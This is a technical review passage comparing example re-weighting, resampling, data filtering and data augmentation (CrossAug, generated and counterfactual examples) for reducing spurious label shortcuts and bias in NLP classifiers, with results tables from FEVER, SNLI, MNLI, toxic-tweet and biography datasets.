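Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, compared dropping with actual loss weights on text. Their models predicted a person's profession, out of 28, from an online biography. They fed representations from BERT, which they did not fine-tune, into a small network. Their fairness measure is the gap between men and women in the share of each profession's members that the model recognises, combined over professions as a root mean square. The figures are averages of five runs:

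| Balanced | Method | Training examples | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | ordinary | 257,000 | 82.3 | 16.0 |
| Gender within each profession | re-weighting | 257,000 | 75.7 | 13.9 |
| Gender within each profession | dropping | 37,000 | 79.4 | 9.7 |
| All 56 combinations | re-weighting | 257,000 | 74.7 | 7.4 |
| All 56 combinations | dropping | 5,000 | 66.1 | 10.9 |

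When the goal was to balance gender within each profession, dropping examples gave higher accuracy and a smaller gap than re-weighting, with a seventh of the data. Noisy gradient steps could explain this, but Han and colleagues did not test that. Re-weighting worked better for making all 56 combinations of gender and profession equally common, since dropping left only about 90 biographies per combination. Balancing gender overall made little difference with either method because the data already had nearly equal numbers of men and women.

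Han and colleagues compare the targets using dropping for the target they propose and re-weighting for the other two, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the target from the effect of the method.

### Filtering out what a shortcut can solve

Dropping examples by group requires knowing the groups. Zhou and colleagues tried two methods of filtering a toxic-tweet dataset that don't require this knowledge. AFLite repeatedly trains simple linear classifiers on parts of the data and removes the held-out examples that most of them get right. DataMaps records how confident a model is in each example's correct label during training and how much that confidence varies, then sorts the examples into easy, ambiguous and hard. Every filtered set kept a third of the tweets and the original proportions of labels.

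The correlations below are between the toxic label and either the estimated probability that a tweet is in African American English (AAE) or the presence of swear words. The false positive rates are in percent, averaged over three runs of RoBERTa-large:

| Training tweets | Correlation, AAE | False positives, AAE | Correlation, swearing | False positives, swearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.41 | 16.8 | 0.67 | 64.7 |
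| Random third | 0.40 | 16.7 | 0.67 | 67.2 |
| AFLite | 0.36 | 16.8 | 0.60 | 68.0 |
| Ambiguous | 0.30 | 16.0 | 0.58 | 64.4 |
| Hard | 0.29 | 13.7 | 0.58 | 62.0 |
| Easy | 0.53 | 19.5 | 0.77 | 60.3 |

Filtering weakened the correlations in the data much more than it changed the models. AFLite lowered both correlations without reducing either false positive rate. The easy tweets had the strongest link between swearing and toxicity, yet training on them gave the lowest false positive rate for swearing. That rate varied by several points between runs, however. Serrano and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they re-weighted examples.

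Training on a random third of the data lowered the ratio between the rates at which the model flagged Black and White authors from 1.74 to 1.60. AFLite lowered it to 1.59, so on that measure its apparent benefit is about the same as the effect of training on less data. Zhou and colleagues did not compare their filters with loss weights. Learned-Mixin, the bias-only method they tested, cut false positives on tweets with swear words to 43.7% but lowered overall F1 from 92.3 to 85.6.

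Training only on difficult examples can also make a model much less accurate. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, selected "forgettable" examples, which a model either gets right and later gets wrong, or never gets right. BERT scored 68.2% on MNLI when trained only on the 63,390 MNLI examples that were forgettable for a simple word-based model, compared with 79.9% when trained on the same number of random examples.

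Their solution was to fine-tune BERT on all the data first and then again on the forgettable examples. On FEVER, this second stage reverses the usual shortcut. In the whole training set, 16.4% of REFUTES claims and 1.2% of the others contain one of six negation words, such as "not" or "never". Among the forgettable examples, the figures are 1.6% and 3.1%. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues set their results beside published scores for re-weighting:

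| Training | Development set | Symmetric, version 1 | Symmetric, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.1 | 57.7 | 64.7 |
| BERT, then forgettable examples | 87.1 | 61.0 | 67.0 |
| BERT, baseline for re-weighting | 85.8 | 57.9 | 64.4 |
| BERT, re-weighted | 85.5 | 61.7 | 66.5 |

The second stage gains 3.3 and 2.3 points over its baseline on the two versions, and re-weighting gains 3.8 and 2.1 over its own. These gains differ by less than the standard deviations of the debiased scores (1.1 to 1.5 points), so the two methods are tied. The second stage does about a point better on the development set.

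This may be the closest thing to a test of Schuster's weights against a change in sampling, but it is unclear which weights produced the scores. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues describe weights based on a model that sees only the claim. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, credit the same score of 66.5 to Schuster and colleagues, but it does not appear in Schuster and colleagues' paper.

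Weights can also partly discard data. Utama and colleagues multiply each example's loss by 1 minus the probability that a shallow model gives the correct label, so an example that model gets right with 95% confidence keeps a twentieth of its weight. On pairs of questions from Quora, this lowered F1 for non-duplicates from 92.9 to 86.7. Making the weights more equal during training raised it to 88.6.

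### Thousands of overlapping phrases

An et al., Idrissi et al. and Han et al. balanced a few known groups. Even the MultiNLI test treats its four negation words as a single attribute. None of the three used weights computed from phrases, and Schuster et al. did not try resampling, so these experiments don't show which method would work better for give-away phrases.

Plain group sampling is impractical for phrases because there are too many groups. Han and colleagues point out that k yes-or-no attributes create 2ᵏ groups. Ten phrases and three labels make 3,072 groups, and 50 phrases make over three quadrillion. Nearly all would be empty, and many of the rest would hold a single claim, so cutting every occupied group to the size of the smallest would leave one claim per group. Balancing one phrase at a time fails too, because adding or removing a claim changes the balance of every phrase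 in it.

However, Schuster's optimiser already accounts for the overlaps, and its solution can be used for sampling. Drawing each claim with probability proportional to 1 + α requires no groups and gives the same expected loss as re-weighting.

Dropping also works in principle if we keep each claim with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight. In the earlier example with "did not" and "at least", where the joint weights run from 1 to 5.8, this would keep about 56 of the 190 claims on average, while re-weighting leaves an effective sample size of about 108. But a single extreme weight lowers the chance of keeping every other claim. If one FEVER claim had a weight of 100, only 1% of the claims with α = 0 would remain.

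Weighted sampling is therefore the practical alternative, and it would be easy to compare directly with weighting the loss. Researchers could compute the weights once with Schuster's script, then fine-tune BERT on FEVER using the weights either to multiply the loss or to set the sampling probabilities, with the same number of steps and several seeds. An and colleagues' analysis suggests that sampling would do better, especially if some weights are very large. But sampling would not supply new counterexamples or balance word combinations that the weights leave unbalanced.

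### Keeping the data realistic

In *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media*, Mozafari and colleagues decided against resampling their tweets because hate speech is a real phenomenon and they wanted to give the classifiers the most realistic data possible. They gave this reason for their first experiments, on detecting hate speech, before they applied Schuster's weights.

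Re-weighting leaves the stored tweets unchanged but changes the distribution that the model learns from, as it did for "did not" on FEVER. Weighted sampling would change the distribution by the same amount on average, so preserving the original mix is not a good reason to prefer weights to sampling. The original mix of the Davidson data was also unrealistic, because its builders had searched for hate speech terms.

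A moderation system has to work on the mix of posts that people write, so its test set should keep that mix even if training changed it by weighting examples, copying them or removing some.

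## Compared with writing new examples

Weighting and sampling can only change how much a dataset's existing examples count. Data augmentation adds new examples, usually by altering existing ones with a program or a language model. Most kinds of augmentation keep the original label, and these do little to weaken the link between give-away phrases and labels. If someone paraphrases all 100 claims that contain "did not" and keeps the phrase in each new version, the 80 REFUTES and 20 SUPPORTS claims become 160 and 40, so 80% of the claims with the phrase are still labeled REFUTES.

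A new example weakens the correlation only if it pairs the phrase with a label the phrase rarely has. Adding 60 SUPPORTS examples with "did not" to the original claims would bring each label to 80, for a total of 160 equally weighted claims. Re-weighting the original claims instead leaves an effective sample size of 64. The real advantage of new examples is smaller than this difference, because examples made from existing claims share most of their words with those claims.

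*Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023) compares augmentation with the kind of weights that Kamiran and Calders use, and concludes that re-weighting can need a larger sample when the label and the attribute are strongly correlated. If the correlation is perfect, no weights can remove it. In SNLI's training data, for example, "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always in a contradiction (Román Jaimes, 2025, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*), so only new examples can balance that bigram.

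### How CrossAug writes new pairs

Lee, Won and colleagues (2021), in *CrossAug*, start from FEVER claims labelled SUPPORTS. One of them is that the film Little Miss Sunshine took over 30 days to shoot, and its evidence gives the same figure. CrossAug then makes new pairs in two steps:

1. BART, a text-generating network, rewrites the claim so that the evidence refutes it. Here it changes "over 30 days" to "less than 10 days". Lee and colleagues had fine-tuned BART on pairs of true and false claims from another dataset.
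2. A program compares the two claims to find the words that changed, looks for the old words in the evidence, and replaces them with the new ones.

Crossing the two claims with the two pieces of evidence gives four pairs:

| Claim | Evidence | Label | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| over 30 days | over 30 days | SUPPORTS | FEVER |
| less than 10 days | over 30 days | REFUTES | step 1 |
| over 30 days | less than 10 days | REFUTES | step 2 |
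| less than 10 days | less than 10 days | SUPPORTS | step 2 |

The Symmetric test set has the same structure, but people wrote its sentences. CrossAug skips the second step if more than three words changed, because replacing longer passages often produces illogical evidence. It still keeps the REFUTES pair from the first step.

The second step seems to be skipped often. In small samples with equal numbers of each label, CrossAug added 0.47 new pairs per original. Only a third of the originals were SUPPORTS, so each SUPPORTS claim produced about 1.4 new pairs instead of three. If BART changed every one of these claims, only about a fifth of them got new evidence. Most of the machine-written claims would then appear only with the REFUTES label, and the wordings BART uses most often could become new phrases that give away the label.

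### Re-weighting and augmentation on the same model

Lee and colleagues compared CrossAug with re-weighting, product of experts (which learns less from claims that a claim-only model classifies correctly) and two kinds of augmentation that keep the label. One, EDA, makes random word edits such as swaps and synonym replacements, and the other paraphrases the claim. They trained BERT for three epochs with each method, using five random seeds.

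Besides FEVER's development set and the Symmetric set, they used two other tests. Adversarial consists of examples designed to make FEVER-trained models fail, and Fool Me Twice (FM2) has claims that crowd workers wrote in a game. These are the average accuracies:

| Training | FEVER development | Symmetric | Adversarial | FM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.2 | 58.8 | 49.7 | 40.8 |
| Random word edits | 85.1 | 58.6 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
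| Paraphrasing | 84.3 | 59.0 | 52.5 | 40.6 |
| Re-weighting | 85.6 | 61.9 | 49.9 | 43.8 |
| Product of experts | 86.5 | 65.3 | 51.1 | 46.7 |
| CrossAug | 85.3 | 68.9 | 51.8 | 44.2 |
| CrossAug, new claims only | 85.7 | 61.0 | 52.0 | 43.1 |
| CrossAug, new evidence only | 85.9 | 67.1 | 51.5 | 43.7 |

This is also an independent check on re-weighting. The method raised the score on the Symmetric set by 3.1 points, close to the gains of 3.3 and 4.2 that Schuster and colleagues had found. It lowered the score on the development set by 0.6 points, with a standard error of about 0.2. Re-weighting therefore probably does lower BERT's score slightly on that set, although Schuster and colleagues' own rerun showed no loss.

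CrossAug scored 7.0 points higher than re-weighting on the Symmetric set, and the standard error of that difference is 0.9. CrossAug had 58% more training data and thus more training steps, but this can't explain the gain, because random edits and paraphrasing doubled the data and left the Symmetric score almost unchanged.

CrossAug's pairs resemble the Symmetric set, which is a better reason for caution. CrossAug gained 10.1 points on the Symmetric set but only 2.1 on Adversarial and 3.4 on FM2. Plain paraphrasing did at least as well on Adversarial. Re-weighting gained 3.0 on FM2, where every method got fewer than half of the pairs right. Averaged over the three tests other than the Symmetric set, product of experts gained 2.5 points, CrossAug 1.6 and re-weighting 0.9.

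In the last two rows, adding only new evidence for the original claims achieved 8.3 of the 10.1 points, and adding only new claims achieved 2.2. New evidence makes the same claim appear with both labels, as in the Symmetric set, so the model has to use the evidence. A new claim that appears only with REFUTES doesn't have this effect. It may still help a little because BART often changes a fact without negating the sentence, which makes negation less typical of REFUTES.

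### New evidence for refuted claims

Because CrossAug starts from SUPPORTS claims, it doesn't produce supporting evidence for the many existing REFUTES claims that contain "did not". Shah, Schuster and Barzilay (2019) generate such evidence in *Automatic Fact-Guided Sentence Modification*. One network masks the words in the evidence that contradict the claim, and another combines the remaining text with the claim. For the claim that Stephen Hillenburg was fascinated with the ocean as a child, their method changed "fascinated with the sky" in his biography to "fascinated with the ocean".

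They generated supporting evidence for 41,850 REFUTES pairs. If machine-written evidence appeared only with SUPPORTS, a model could learn to predict SUPPORTS from its style, so they also added paraphrased refuting evidence for the same claims. The added refuting evidence weakens the balancing. For "did not", adding one pair of each kind for every REFUTES claim lowers the REFUTES share from 83% to only about 62%, while re-weighting lowers it to 35%.

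Shah and colleagues compared their method with simpler ways of producing the supporting evidence. The extended test adds 1,000 pairs, half of them with supporting evidence by crowd workers:

| Supporting evidence | Symmetric test | Extended test |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 66.1 | 77.0 |
| Paraphrase of the claim | 64.6 | 77.4 |
| Copy of the claim | 63.6 | 77.4 |
| Written from the claim alone | 65.0 | 76.8 |
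| Masked evidence and claim, simpler generator | 63.7 | 78.5 |
| Full method | 67.8 | 80.0 |

On the Symmetric test, all four simpler methods did worse than adding no examples. Shah and colleagues explain that copies and paraphrases of a claim do not read like Wikipedia. Such examples may also teach the model that evidence with the same words as the claim supports it, which is another shortcut.

The full method gains 1.7 points on the Symmetric test, or about nine of 534 pairs, which is too few to be convincing when each method has only one score. The paper's headline result, a 13% reduction in errors, comes from the extended test. The crowd workers for that test imitated the augmentation procedure, and they started from 500 refuted pairs that were in FEVER's training data.

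These scores can't be compared directly with CrossAug's because Shah and colleagues used the second version of the Symmetric set. Ordinary BERT scores 66.1% on that version, but 58.8% in Lee's experiment. Shah's 534 test pairs are exactly three quarters of the 712 in the released version, so the team presumably left out the original FEVER pairs. If so, the higher baseline can't be due to the original pairs, and the new pairs in the second version may be easier.

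### Generating a dataset and filtering it

A generator can also write examples from scratch. In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 to write a premise, a label and a hypothesis. They kept only examples in which a separate classifier was confident of the label.

They then filtered out examples with features that were too strongly tied to their label. The features include single words, bigrams, sentence length and the prediction of a hypothesis-only model. For a feature that occurs in n examples, a share p of them with a given label, the strength of the link is

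z = (p − 1/3) / √( (1/3)(2/3) / n )

The z-statistic measures how far a feature's share of a label is from an equal share, in standard errors. A word that occurs ten times, always in contradictions, has a z of 4.5. "Nobody" in SNLI has a z of 68. The filter builds the new dataset in batches, recalculating z after each one and rejecting further examples that combine a high-scoring feature with its usual label.

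Without the filter, augmentation would have made the problem worse. GPT-2 reproduced SNLI's spurious correlations so often that the filter removed about 85% of its output. Wu and colleagues therefore trained it further to avoid the words involved, which made more of its examples usable.

SNLI-hard consists of the test examples that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong. BERT's accuracies were:

| Training | SNLI | SNLI-hard |
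|---|---|---|
| Original data | 90.45 | 80.34 |
| Original data plus filtered new data | 90.67 | 81.78 |
| Filtered original and new data | 88.08 | 82.82 |
| Product of experts, original data | 90.25 | 82.92 |
| Debiased focal loss, published score | 89.57 | 83.01 |
| Product of experts, filtered data | 87.65 | 84.48 |

Debiased focal loss, a form of re-weighting, matches the best generated dataset on SNLI-hard and loses less accuracy on the ordinary test. The two scores come from different teams, but they provide no evidence that writing new examples works better than re-weighting here. Combining the approaches worked best on the hard examples, although it lowered the score on ordinary SNLI by 2.8 points.

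The new data helped larger models less. Averaged over five difficult tests, the gain was 2.3 points for RoBERTa-base, 1.2 for RoBERTa-large and 1.1 for ALBERT-xxlarge.

### When counterfactual examples add shortcuts

People can also write counterfactual examples, which are existing examples with a small edit that changes the label. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, studied a set that crowd workers had made from SNLI. The workers relied on negation, as the original annotators had. Contradictions made up an even larger share of the examples with "no" or "not" after the editing than before.

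Joshi and He tested RoBERTa on examples that contain a negation but are not contradictions. Accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary SNLI examples and 55.7% after training on the same number of examples that included the edited ones. On an artificial negation test, accuracy was 57.5% without the edited examples and 49.6% with them. The edits also strengthened the link between word overlap and entailment.

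Balanced edits can still teach a model to ignore useful words. If every edit changes a verb, such as "eating" to "drinking", all the other words appear equally often with both labels. The model then learns to ignore them, including words like "two" and "three" that can determine the label in other sentences. RoBERTa trained on edits that only insert words scored 55.0% on edits involving negation, compared with 69.3% after ordinary training. In a simple linear model, Joshi and He prove that augmentation increases the error if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the useful signal.

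Variety matters more than quantity. With the number of examples fixed, accuracy on MNLI rose as the training data covered more types of edit. But the edited SNLI data outperformed ordinary data only below about 2,000 examples. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found no obvious value in paying crowd workers for such edits as training data.

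These results don't contradict CrossAug's. The SNLI workers made edits without checking which words went with which labels, whereas CrossAug's best pairs keep the claim fixed and change the evidence. But CrossAug's edits are also narrow, replacing a few words at a time, which could be why it gains less on tests with a different structure.

### Large language models as writers

*RAZOR* (Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2024) directly compares re-weighting with using examples written by a large language model. The method replaces existing examples instead of adding new ones. It finds claims whose words and word positions are typical of one label, has GPT-3.5 write alternatives that fit the same evidence and label, and keeps the least typical one. A second query to GPT-3.5 checks the label. In a sample of 500 claims, this removed 36% of the occurrences of "no" and "not".

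| Training | BERT, FEVER | BERT, adversarial | RoBERTa, FEVER | RoBERTa, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.9 | 64.1 | 90.1 | 67.0 |
| Re-weighting | 87.5 | 64.5 | 89.1 | 67.2 |
| Product of experts | 86.3 | 65.2 | 90.2 | 68.0 |
| CrossAug | 90.3 | 63.6 | 91.0 | 67.0 |
| RAZOR | 88.7 | 66.7 | 90.5 | 69.2 |

On the adversarial test, RAZOR scores about 2 points higher than re-weighting with both models. The reported standard deviations for the two methods are also about 2 points, so this is at best weak evidence that RAZOR works better. Re-weighting gained less than half a point on this test, as it did in Lee's experiment.

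Methods rank differently in different teams' experiments. CrossAug raised BERT's accuracy on ordinary FEVER by 2.4 points here but lowered it by 0.8 in Lee's experiment. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), a survey, reports that subtracting a claim-only model's output scored at least 5.85 points higher than CrossAug on unbiased claims. In Yang and colleagues' experiments with BERT, the same method scored 7.4 points lower than CrossAug on the adversarial test.

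Román Jaimes targets the phrases more directly, selecting 20 SNLI bigrams with a variant of LMI that uses the logarithm of a bigram's frequency. Plain LMI ranks "in the" first for contradiction, while the variant ranks "nobody is" first. GPT-5-mini then edits the premise to change the label without changing the hypothesis. For the hypothesis "The boys are outside", it edits a premise about two boys on a trampoline to put them indoors. Two language models must approve every edit.

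The resulting test set pairs each original with its edited version, so "nobody is" appears with contradiction exactly half the time. ELECTRA-Small, a compact relative of BERT, got both versions right in 63.5% of pairs before the extra training and 81.0% after it. Training only on such pairs lowered accuracy on ordinary SNLI from 89.4% to 84.1%. Mixing in an equal number of random SNLI examples, redrawn each epoch, limited the loss to one percentage point without reducing the gain. However, the same procedure produced the training and test pairs, and Joshi and He found that models do best on the kinds of edit they have trained on. The experiment did not compare this method with re-weighting.

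Language models that write without such constraints create their own strong give-away phrases. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received. BERT classified 86 to 96% of the resulting examples correctly from the hypothesis alone, compared with 72% for SNLI. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in 133,629 training pairs, mostly to contradict a premise. These models date from 2023, and newer ones may vary their wording more, but a dataset's builders can easily run the same hypothesis-only test.

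A language model's edits can also help without being used as training data. *UNMASK* has GPT-4o remove a suspected shortcut from a text without changing the correct label, then checks whether the classifier's prediction shifts. BERT depended on nine of ten suspected features in MNLI, and RoBERTa on six. *UNMASK* then retrains only the classifier's final layer on existing examples, balanced for the confirmed features. Wrong edits can therefore lead to wrong conclusions about which features the classifier depends on, but they never enter the training set.

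### Cost, labels and small datasets

Re-weighting takes far less computation, since it needs no generator and adds no training examples. Wu and colleagues spent about 24 hours training each generator and 35 hours producing its examples, on one A100 graphics processor. Using an existing language model avoids that training, but *SALAD* (2025), which trains classifiers on counterfactuals from a language model, notes that many such methods still need people or additional models to verify the data. *CoBA* (2025) also reports that examples generated to counter one model's biases may not work for another.

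Generated examples also introduce label errors. CrossAug automatically assigns REFUTES to every claim that BART changed. If BART turned "Shakira is Colombian" into "Shakira is Canadian", CrossAug would label the pair REFUTES, although FEVER's guidelines favoured NOT ENOUGH INFO for that claim. In a sample of 300 examples per model, Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels but only 84% of Mistral's, compared with 93% for SNLI. Re-weighting creates no wrong labels, though it can give more weight to examples that are already mislabelled.

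Writing new examples has its clearest advantage over re-weighting when data is scarce. Lee and colleagues trained BERT on samples of 240 to 2,427 FEVER examples. Training with CrossAug on the largest sample, about 1% of the data, gave better results on the Symmetric set than ordinary training on the full dataset. Product of experts brought little or no improvement except on FM2.

Re-weighting would probably work poorly with so few examples too. If a claim has about eight words, the LMI score of "did not" implies that the phrase appears in roughly 4% of REFUTES claims and 0.2% of SUPPORTS claims. A balanced sample of 240 would then contain about three REFUTES claims with the phrase and most likely no SUPPORTS claim with it to give more weight to.

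The two approaches could also be combined, but none of these studies tried this with Schuster's weights. Adding 500 correctly labelled counterexamples for "nobody" to SNLI would reduce the weight each counterexample needs from about 364 to about 9, and raise the effective sample size from at most 29 to about 1,100.
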